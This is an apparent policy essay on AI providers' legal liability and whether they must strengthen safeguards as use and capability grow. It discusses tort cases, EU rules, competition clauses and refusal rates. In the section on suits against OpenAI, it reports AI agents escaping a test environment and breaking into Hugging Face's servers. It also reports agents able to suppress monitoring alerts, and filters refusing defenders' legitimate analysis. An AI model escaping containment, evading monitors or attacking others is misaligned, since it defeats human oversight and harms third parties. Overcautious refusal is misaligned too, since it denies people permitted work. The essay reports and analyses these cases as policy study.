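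The burden includes what users lose as well as what the provider spends, since a strict filter also blocks harmless requests. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts this as an advantage of negligence over strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He imagines a user who asks for code that somebody could misuse. Under strict liability, the developer would have a strong reason to refuse even if this user was probably honest, whereas negligence only requires it to be reasonable, so it can take the benefit to honest users into account.

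### Why matching the industry is not enough

A provider could be liable even if its safeguards are as good as anyone else's. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owner of two tugs responsible for the loss of barges full of coal in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio weather reports would have warned their crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug companies did not supply them, but Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

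Industry custom still counts as evidence. If every developer leaves out a precaution, perhaps nobody has found a version that works. But *The T.J. Hooper* matters for companies that hold back because their rivals do. Anthropic, for instance, does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. A court applying the case could still ask whether a recommended precaution was available and worth its cost, and Anthropic would have trouble claiming it did not know about a precaution it had recommended.

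Negligence is also broad. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, and he points out that it covers harm from models that are stolen, used internally or released with published weights. He expects more care with more dangerous models. A model that could attack critical infrastructure largely on its own calls for more caution, and a better reason for release, than one that finds flaws in simple code. The California legislature's findings in Senate Bill 53 similarly describe developers' due care as "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", although a finding does not create an enforceable duty.

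Until recently, software companies seldom faced such suits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, describes an implicit "liability wall" around software. Most tort law concerns physical harm, lawyers have struggled to say what counts as careful programming, and customers sign contracts in which the developer disclaims responsibility. AI providers have less protection in one respect. American internet platforms are usually not liable for what their users post, but Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, report general agreement that this immunity does not cover text a company's own model generates.

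### Whether a provider must improve what it has already released

American courts have long resisted a general duty to retrofit, or add new protections to products already sold. The Kansas Supreme Court declined to create one in 1993, in a case about a farm cultivator, and Michigan's highest court did the same in 1995 in a case about a metalworking press. Both preferred to leave recalls to legislatures and agencies. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, a seller may have to warn buyers about a serious danger it discovers after the sale, if it can find them and the risk justifies the effort. It is generally liable over a recall only if it fails to carry out one the government ordered, or if it begins one voluntarily and handles it carelessly.

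The usual reasons for this reluctance are practical. A manufacturer would have to trace machines that owners have moved, altered or resold, and pay to rebuild each one. Manufacturers might also make fewer improvements to new models if each one created a duty to rebuild the older ones.

Most of this does not apply to a service that runs on its provider's own computers. The company behind Spanner can change a filter once and protect all 5 million users the same afternoon, without tracing anything. It is also hard to say that the company has already sold them anything, because its model writes each answer on request. A court could ask whether the company was careful today, just as it would ask a bus company about the state of its brakes this morning and not only on the day it bought the bus.

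The worry about discouraging improvements does apply to AI providers. If inventing a better filter for its newest model made a provider negligent for leaving it off older ones, the provider would have some reason not to invent it. Negligence law partly addresses this because liability depends on whether the benefit of adding the filter would justify the burden, but the provider still risks a lawsuit over that question.

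A developer that publishes its model's weights is in nearly the same position as the maker of the cultivator, since it cannot get the copies back. A provider that hosts a model for business customers is in between, since it can change or withdraw an old version, but only by disrupting the businesses that depend on it.

American courts have not yet settled this question. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has even clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, ordinary negligence applies, and product liability cases about cultivators and presses should have little bearing on it.

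### Europe's new rules on updates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, deals directly with updates. It covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud services, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

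A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. But it loses this defense if the defect was caused by a software update, a substantial modification or a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety", and that cause was within its control. A manufacturer that is able to supply updates has that control, so a hosted AI service stays under its provider's control for as long as the provider runs it.

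The wording suggests a duty to maintain safeguards more than a duty to scale them. A person is entitled to expect the same safety whether a service has 10 million users or a billion, so growth in users alone does not make it defective. What people use the service for can matter more. If millions begin to ask Spanner about painkillers, that becomes a foreseeable use, and the product may be defective if it handles such questions badly. A product does not become defective merely because a better version exists, a rule similar to the California ruling on the Golden Gate Bridge.

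Strict liability still gives a growing provider a different reason to strengthen its safeguards. If Spanner injures a thousand times as many people, its provider owes compensation to a thousand times as many, whether or not it was careless. A safeguard that prevents $300 million of compensable injuries therefore saves the provider up to $300 million. The incentive grows in proportion to the harm, and nobody has to decide how careful the provider should have been.

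However, the directive allows only natural persons to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A company could not sue under it if an AI agent broke into its systems.

The directive's reach over existing services is also uncertain. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This would matter for a service like ChatGPT, whose underlying models change every few months. Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. Only Hungary had done so by June 2026, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not yet published a draft,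 although the government had indicated that it would meet the deadline. The European Commission withdrew a proposal specifically about AI liability in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. The withdrawal leaves claims based on fault to national law.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation, creates a duty to supply updates rather than only liability for failing to supply them. As adopted, most of it applies from December 2027. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and provide security updates free of charge. Article 13 allows a software company to update only its latest version if users of older versions can switch without extra cost (European Union, 2024). Recital 31, in the regulation's preamble, states that a manufacturer may be liable under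 the directive if a missing security update causes damage.

The regulation is about protecting products from attackers, so it covers only some AI safeguards. It would probably apply to a chatbot's phone app and the servers the app depends on, but it may not apply to a service that people reach only through a website. A provider would have to fix a flaw that lets strangers read users' conversations, but probably would not have to fix a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

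### The suits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits filed in 2026 may show how far existing law goes, but no court has yet tested their allegations at trial.

The incident behind the newest of them took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. AI agents got out of it and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21 and later called it a "warning shot".

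On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face hack. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, which is a legal wrong against the community as a whole. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices in question.

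OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company added that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The complaint about being singled out may well be fair, but as a legal defense it would face the same difficulty as the tug owner's in 1932, because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless.

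Ordinary negligence law might not have covered the incident. According to Townhall, Glock explained that there is no tort case without actual damages. Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating, but Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. An attorney general can seek an order to change dangerous practices without first proving a compensable loss, and so can respond to a near miss like this one. The incident therefore falls under state enforcement of broad statutes, which is closer to regulation than to the victims' compensation claims Glock describes.

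Other states have sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, and eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), their main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and created a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. They also want the court to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

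OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, and a spokesperson said that no system was perfect. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the states dispute that safeguards introduced in August, in a version for teenagers, make the service safe enough. These suits may not settle whether providers have a duty to strengthen safeguards as use and capability grow, because a court could find OpenAI's advertising misleading without deciding how much protection it owed its users.

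British Columbia's suit against OpenAI comes closer. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, five of them children at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. In September the province sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. It wants compensation, including the cost of a new school, and an order to prevent a repeat. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* quotes the claim that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the attack.

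OpenAI has said it saw no evidence of an imminent attack at the time. Altman apologized to the town in April, and the company says it would have reported the account under its later rules. It has also asked the court to dismiss separate suits by victims' families, arguing that British Columbia is the right place to hear them. A Canadian court would probably award much less, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

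The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If so, OpenAI treated the size of its service as a reason to do less. Hand's formula does not support that reasoning. If the danger from one account justifies a call to the police, so does the danger from each of a thousand similar accounts, and the provider has the revenue from a larger service to pay for the calls. A high rate of false alarms would be a better defense, because each mistaken report sends the police to an innocent person's home.

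### Proof, ruin and delay

Even where the law requires more care, a provider that fails to take it may not have to pay damages. An injured person generally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the earlier example, the service with 1.2 billion users injures 120 people a year, and the missing safeguard would have prevented 60 of those injuries. Each injured person can show only a 50% chance that the safeguard would have protected them, which is just short of that standard. Without other evidence of which injuries it would have prevented, a clearly careless provider might owe nothing to any of them.

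Some claimants will have such evidence, for example a conversation that the missing filter would obviously have stopped. To help claimants prove carelessness itself, Ramakrishnan also proposes letting the jury infer negligence from a model's plainly flawed behavior alone, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. The European directive goes further and requires a court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity and shows that the defect or link is likely, though the company can rebut the presumption. Both ideas change the ordinary law of negligence, which counts somewhat against the claim that that law is already adequate.

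American law may also be reluctant to blame a provider for what its users do. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, Ball argues that the United States has eliminated or severely limited the tort liability of railroads, telephone and power companies, and internet services for customers' misuse of what they provide. If lawmakers treated AI the same way, providers could escape liability for the harms most central to the capability view.

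Liability also gives too weak an incentive when the harm exceeds the company's value. Suppose a provider worth $2 trillion has a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $5 million per death, the loss would be $5 trillion, so a safeguard that removed the danger would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. Hand's formula would require the safeguard even if it cost $300 million a year. But the company can lose at most $2 trillion, so the safeguard is worth no more than $200 million a year to its shareholders, who would do better without it.

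This figure for the company's value is plausible. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites a report that Anthropic might go public at close to $2 trillion. It also argues that every tool for compensating victims assumes that someone can pay for the harm afterward. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages to smaller cases when the same conduct also risked a disaster too large to compensate. That might restore much of the missing incentive, but courts would have to award damages for harm that did not happen. Insurers could also charge riskier providers more, if they were willing to cover such losses. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) treats the availability of insurance as one factor that should determine how much liability is reasonable.

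Liability can discourage the research that safeguards depend on. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating and disclosing new risks because their findings can help plaintiffs. The California suit gives his worry some support. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts, its research on how hard capable models are to supervise, and its years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. In American courts, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence. This protection should help OpenAI keep its new rule on reporting accounts from counting as an admission in the British Columbia case, but it does not cover research or warnings from before the harm.

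Courts are also slow. Hand's decision about the radios came four years after the gale, and *Baldwin* came five years after the crash. ChatGPT reached its present size in less than four years. The prospect of a suit can lead a company to take care sooner, but it is a vague guide to how much care the law requires until courts have decided some cases, and parties often settle first. In 2025, a Florida court refused to dismiss the claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, in a suit over a teenager's death. The parties settled that case and four related ones by January 2026, so those cases produced no judgment on how much care the company had owed.

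Kevin Frazier argues in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that it is premature to rely heavily on tort law while people are still working out what they expect of AI, and he doubts that judges have the expertise to apply it consistently. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that he underestimates both the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. Frazier's point seems strongest for new dangers such as escaping AI agents, with which judges have almost no experience. It is weaker for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm, since courts have long dealt with people and products that cause that kind of harm.

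### Whether regulation should shield a company from suits

Many who value liability also want regulation. A Lawfare article gives tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role in governing frontier AI and describes regulation as probably the better choice if only one were available. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability at length, also concludes that the country urgently needs regulators or neutral experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

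Amodei took this position in his November proposals for legislation, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He wants companies to be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He argues that liability alone cannot ensure safety, but he opposes any law that would weaken it and does not think that complying with regulation should protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and he thinks the incentives from liability are not aligned well enough to ensure safety on their own.

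Refusing such a shield is close to what American courts usually do already. They tend to treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not as proof, since a rule may set only a minimum. This matters for a scaling duty because a legislature that fixes a user threshold or a capability test will sometimes get it wrong or leave it unchanged for too long. If compliance were a complete defense, a provider that met an outdated rule would have no legal reason to do more. Without that defense, a jury could still find that a careful company would have gone further, but the provider cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough.

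Amodei's proposal is still less strict than the European directive, under which a provider may have to pay damages even if it was not careless. His standard also requires an injured person to prove what went wrong inside a company that holds nearly all the evidence. The embedded evaluators and mandatory risk assessments he proposes as regulation could produce some of that evidence before anyone sues.

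## The case against a provider's duty to keep strengthening safeguards

Some opponents of a duty to keep strengthening safeguards argue that other people are better placed to prevent harm from AI. Others argue that a company that tightens its safeguards alone will fall behind laxer rivals, or that stronger safeguards cost too much. Opponents seldom argue that AI is harmless.

### Whether safety belongs further from the model

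Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, not as an emerging superintelligence. They do not think this makes AI harmless, and they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

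Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the context it needs to recognize misuse. An attacker who wants to break into a company might ask a model to summarize an employee's public posts, and then to write a friendly e-mail that mentions the employee's hobby. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the plan that connects them exists only in the attacker's own software, so the model cannot tell fraud from marketing. Making the model stricter will either block honest marketers or fail to stop the attacker, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that further work can fix this. If they are right, a duty to strengthen a model's refusals as use grows would make developers spend more and more on the wrong defense.

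Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defenses where attacks occur. Against fraudulent e-mail, these are mail filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. Against biological weapons, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Such defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They also fear that central control would leave many applications relying on the same few models, so that one flaw would expose them all.

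Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that extraordinary government action, including bans on products that are too dangerous to sell, burdens the companies that make tools instead of the people who misuse them. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in 2026 that AI's unpredictable dangers justify such action. They point to fuzzers, programs that search for security flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. Narayanan defended the broader view again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

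OpenAI's leaders make a similar case for resilience. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seat belts, traffic laws, driver's licenses, crash tests and roads. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, writing for the OpenAI Foundation, cites fire and electricity and concludes that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe". The foundation was then finalizing more than $130 million in grants for resilience.

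The car is a poor example for excusing manufacturers, because governments came to require carmakers to make the car itself safer, through seat belts and crash tests. Imbue, an AI company, recounts that carmakers had insisted that governments bore the greater burden, through better roads, licensing and traffic management. Seat belts became part of the US federal standard only in the 1960s, when cars were already everywhere. Better roads had not removed the need for safer cars, though the new standard applied to new cars and so was not quite a scaling duty.

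Some harms also cannot be stopped once the service has responded. A mail server can filter a fraudulent e-mail, but when a chatbot deepens a teenager's despair, or Spanner tells someone to work on a live wire, there may be nobody else who can intervene before the injury. Narayanan and Kapoor want control to be as close to the user as possible, and in these cases the closest party able to act is often the company running the service.

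Resilience also depends on public bodies that have so far done little. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that American policy on it has been "underwhelming", because resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Zaremba adds that building resilience took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, while AI is changing within years. A provider can usually change its service sooner than a government can equip every school and hospital against attack.

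The resilience argument therefore limits the duty more than it rejects it. It is a good reason not to expect developers to prevent misuse when the harmful part happens where they can't see it. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training models to refuse creates friction for casual attackers, and they favor incident reporting and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. Altman (2026) likewise writes in *Our principles* that OpenAI must also make its systems safe and not rely on resilience alone.

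### Dividing the duty between developer and deployer

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation may make developers responsible for risks in particular deployments, which developers could not manage because nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. This objection is weak for ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and deploys. It is much stronger when a bank builds an assistant for six million customers on another company's model.

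| | Developer | Deployer, such as the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | Traffic from each business customer, and patterns across all of them | How many people use the service, who they are and what they rely on it for |
| Usually cannot see | How many people are behind the traffic, or what happens after an answer | Attacks on other deployers, or changes inside the model |
| Can change | Training, filters on all traffic, and terms of access | Instructions, tools, age checks, human support, and which functions to offer |

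If a bank's assistant goes from giving opening hours to advising customers on their debts, a wrong answer could now lead to someone losing their home. Traffic might barely rise, so the developer would not notice, and only the bank would know that the stakes had changed. But if a fraudster tries the same trick on the assistants of forty companies, each deployer sees one strange conversation, and only the developer can see all forty.

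A reasonable division would make each company responsible for the growth it can see and the safeguards it can change, and require each to share what the other needs to know. The bank would count its users, reassess the service before adding a riskier task, and tell the developer about both. The developer would strengthen the model and the filters that protect every deployer, and warn the bank about the model's known failures and upcoming changes. A deployer that hid its growth would be liable for the consequences.

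Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a developer is expected to revisit its risk report when the systems around its model change, but it can do so only if deployers report those changes. A small deployer may know its customers well but have no staff who can test an AI model. The developer can run those tests once for thousands of such deployers and recover the cost through its fees.

Without a clear division, each company could assume that the other was watching.

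### Whether one company can act alone

Under the competition argument, safeguards should grow with danger, but one company should not have to strengthen them regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to build protections while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

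The argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that one company's system adds given what rivals' systems already make possible. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to someone planning a biological attack, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. If one company adds an excellent filter, the attacker can use one of the other four models, so the chance stays close to 1%.

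Anthropic has therefore made some commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
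- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automating AI research, so the promises to delay do not cover a model that is dangerous only because it helps people make weapons.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

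Critics worry that such clauses lead to a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's weak protections as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger protections than the rival prevents the simplest version, since two companies that both follow it cannot keep lowering their protections below each other's. But it sets the minimum just above the protections of the least careful rival, which could be very weak. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors applies only if all of them have strong protections, so a single reckless company would release Anthropic from it.

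GovAI points out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong promised safeguards, which the company could lower if competitors did not keep up. The new policy begins with weaker promises, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. GovAI fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new forms of transparency. It also regrets the loss of a possible warning to governments, which might have acted if a leading company had stopped work over safety.

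GovAI nevertheless came to view the new policy more favorably. The old promise already had an escape clause, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency" and later applied whenever a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. A company that leaves in place a promise it does not expect to honor has an incentive to argue that the danger is small, so GovAI prefers a weaker promise that the company intends to honor. This is a fair defense of Anthropic's candor, but it does not show that the remaining protections are adequate.

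A deeper problem with the marginal-risk argument is that every company can use it at once. In the example, each of the five companies can truthfully claim that its own filter would change almost nothing, although the five filters together could remove most of the danger. The sensible response is a rule that binds all five. Anthropic agrees, and recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules based on capability, and in the meantime has announced support for four California bills on AI safety.

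The competition argument is also much weaker for some harms than for others. If an attacker compares models before choosing one, nearly all the injuries that one provider's safeguard would prevent may happen anyway through a rival's service. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT probably did not choose it for its weak safeguards, so almost none of the injuries that a safeguard would prevent there would happen through a rival instead. Competition therefore gives OpenAI little excuse for leaving that teenager unprotected.

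Even for attackers, *s* is low while a company's model is clearly the best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking abilities in 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two leading models with published weights performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A leading developer's safeguards can therefore give defenders a few months to repair their systems.

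Anthropic has made it harder for itself to rely quietly on the marginal-risk argument. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees its mission, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's protections with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Anthropic still judges whether it has enough evidence about its competitors.

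The competition argument gives a company some reason to reject a duty that binds it alone, mainly where attackers can easily switch to another model. It is a poor objection to a law that binds every serious competitor, although one country's law may not reach developers in another.

### Wrong refusals and watched users

Stronger safeguards refuse some harmless requests by mistake, and the number of mistakes grows with use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it later used against weapons requests, had raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points in testing. In January 2026 it reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, the 0.38-point increase would mean about 10 million more refusals a day, and the 0.05% rate would mean about 1.3 million refusals a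 day. Presumably most of those requests would be harmless.

An average also doesn't show who gets refused. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the providers' filters blocked because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice that defenders should have such a model vetted and ready before an incident.

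This single incident does not establish how often filters obstruct defenders, but it shows that a filter can refuse very few requests overall and still stop nearly all of one expert's work during an emergency.

The usual remedy is to exempt people the provider has vetted, as Anthropic does under ASL-3. To help in an emergency, approval would have to come beforehand or within minutes. The improvement in Anthropic's refusal rate also suggests that safeguards can get better without getting stricter. A provider could meet a duty to keep strengthening safeguards by replacing a crude filter with one that catches more attacks and blocks fewer honest users.

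Monitoring has a different drawback, since it requires the provider to examine what people write. Suppose one in a million of a service's 1.2 billion users, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag 1,080 dangerous people and about 1.2 million innocent ones. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it will still flag about 12,000 innocent people, or about eleven for each dangerous one. The provider must then have someone read the flagged conversations or act without reading them.

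A provider might reduce these errors by giving the system more information, such as a user's search history. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security that a program should get only the access it needs. It also creates a collection of personal data that thieves could steal.

These are strong reasons for a provider to be careful about how it responds to a flag. Showing someone a crisis line number by mistake does little harm, but a provider should require much better evidence, and usually human review, before it reports someone to the police. These reasons are weaker grounds for leaving safeguards as they are, because a provider can also reduce risk without monitoring anyone more closely, for example by withholding a dangerous function or retraining the model.

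### Rules that only large companies can afford

Large companies can spread the cost of tests and audits over more users, so strict rules may drive small companies out of the market and leave the public dependent on a few large ones. In an August open letter, Microsoft (2026) argues that relying on a small number of closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure.

A duty that becomes stricter only with growth is easier on small companies than one that applies in full at release. California's Senate Bill 53 already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and Anthropic recommends sparing them unnecessary compliance work. But exempting small companies makes more sense for rules based on how widely a model is used than for rules based on what it can do. A small company that cannot afford to protect a dangerous model could rent a safer one from a larger developer.

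The cost argument is an objection only to a duty to strengthen safeguards regardless of cost. A duty based on Hand's formula, for example, would already include these costs in a safeguard's burden.

### Models that nobody can update

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the clearest exception to a continuing duty, since it would make little sense to require a developer to update copies it cannot reach. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because of classifiers that made it refuse dangerous requests, and that this approach will never work for open models. Anyone running the weights on their own computer can leave the classifiers out.

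Microsoft replies that openness itself improves safety, because many teams can examine a model and defenders get tools comparable to attackers'. The Hugging Face incident supports the point about defenders, since an open model did the work that hosted models refused to do.

But because developers can't correct an open model after release, there is reason to require more of them beforehand. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends clear thresholds for open release, more resilient societies, and safeguards built into the weights, such as "machine unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model. Critics say unlearning methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, so for now safety probably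 depends mainly on the release thresholds.

Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. By August, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, the White House reportedly had a narrower plan to bring open models into its AI framework once their hacking abilities matched those of Anthropic's Mythos. This capability threshold would apply before release, when the developer can still act on it.

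Some of the duty also remains after an open model is released. Many people use open models through a hosting company, which is itself a provider and can add filters, watch for misuse and count its users like any other provider. The original developer can warn users about flaws and make the next version safer. However, someone who runs a private copy has no provider.

This limits what duties on hosted services can achieve against determined attackers, who can switch to a private copy of a model as soon as one is good enough. Hugging Face switched to one during an emergency. Most people who ask a chatbot about their homework, health or wiring will not download a model to avoid safeguards, so stronger safeguards on hosted services would still affect them.

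## Does risk grow with use and capability?

Whether an AI service becomes more dangerous as it grows depends on whether "more dangerous" refers to the risk to each user, the total harm, or the chance that something terrible happens at least once. Arguments for a scaling duty usually assume that growth does make a service more dangerous. A skeptic could reply that ChatGPT is no more dangerous to any one user than it would be with only a thousand users. Both can be right, because the skeptic's reply concerns only the risk to each user.

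### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose each user of Spanner, the imaginary home-repair assistant, has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of following an answer that causes a gas explosion, and this chance stays the same as the service grows.

| Users | Risk per user per year | Expected explosions per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
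| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 in 100 million | 12 | Over 99.99% |

If *n* is the number of users and *p* is each user's chance, the expected number of explosions is *n* × *p*. The last column takes one more step. A single user avoids an explosion with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* users avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one explosion is

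1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A homeowner deciding whether to use Spanner needs to know only the risk per user, however popular the service is. A fire department needs to know the expected number of fires. The chance of at least one matters most for a disaster so bad that nobody would accept even one. While that chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to use. Once it nears 100%, only the expected number still rises noticeably as use grows.

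In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a similar example. A model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, will give one harmful answer a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days would have none and others two or more.) At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of about 2.6 billion messages a day, the same failure rate would mean about 2,600 harmful answers a day.

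The result depends on what *n* counts. For ordinary mistakes, it is better to count answers than people, because use has grown faster than the number of users. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reports that use of search had nearly tripled in a year and that Codex, its coding agent, had grown fivefold to more than 2 million weekly users. For deliberate attacks, *n* should count the people who would attempt one. Their number may barely change as a service grows from 100 million users to a billion, because attackers look for the most useful model regardless of how many other people use it.

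The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update disables Spanner's gas filter for a day. That chance doesn't depend on the number of users, but the failure would affect far more homes with a billion users than with a thousand. A provider can limit this kind of harm by sending each update to a small share of users first, even without improving the filter.

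Finally, *p* can change as a service grows. It may rise when new users ask questions the provider never tested, or fall when the provider fixes the faults millions of people report.

### Why small tests miss rare failures

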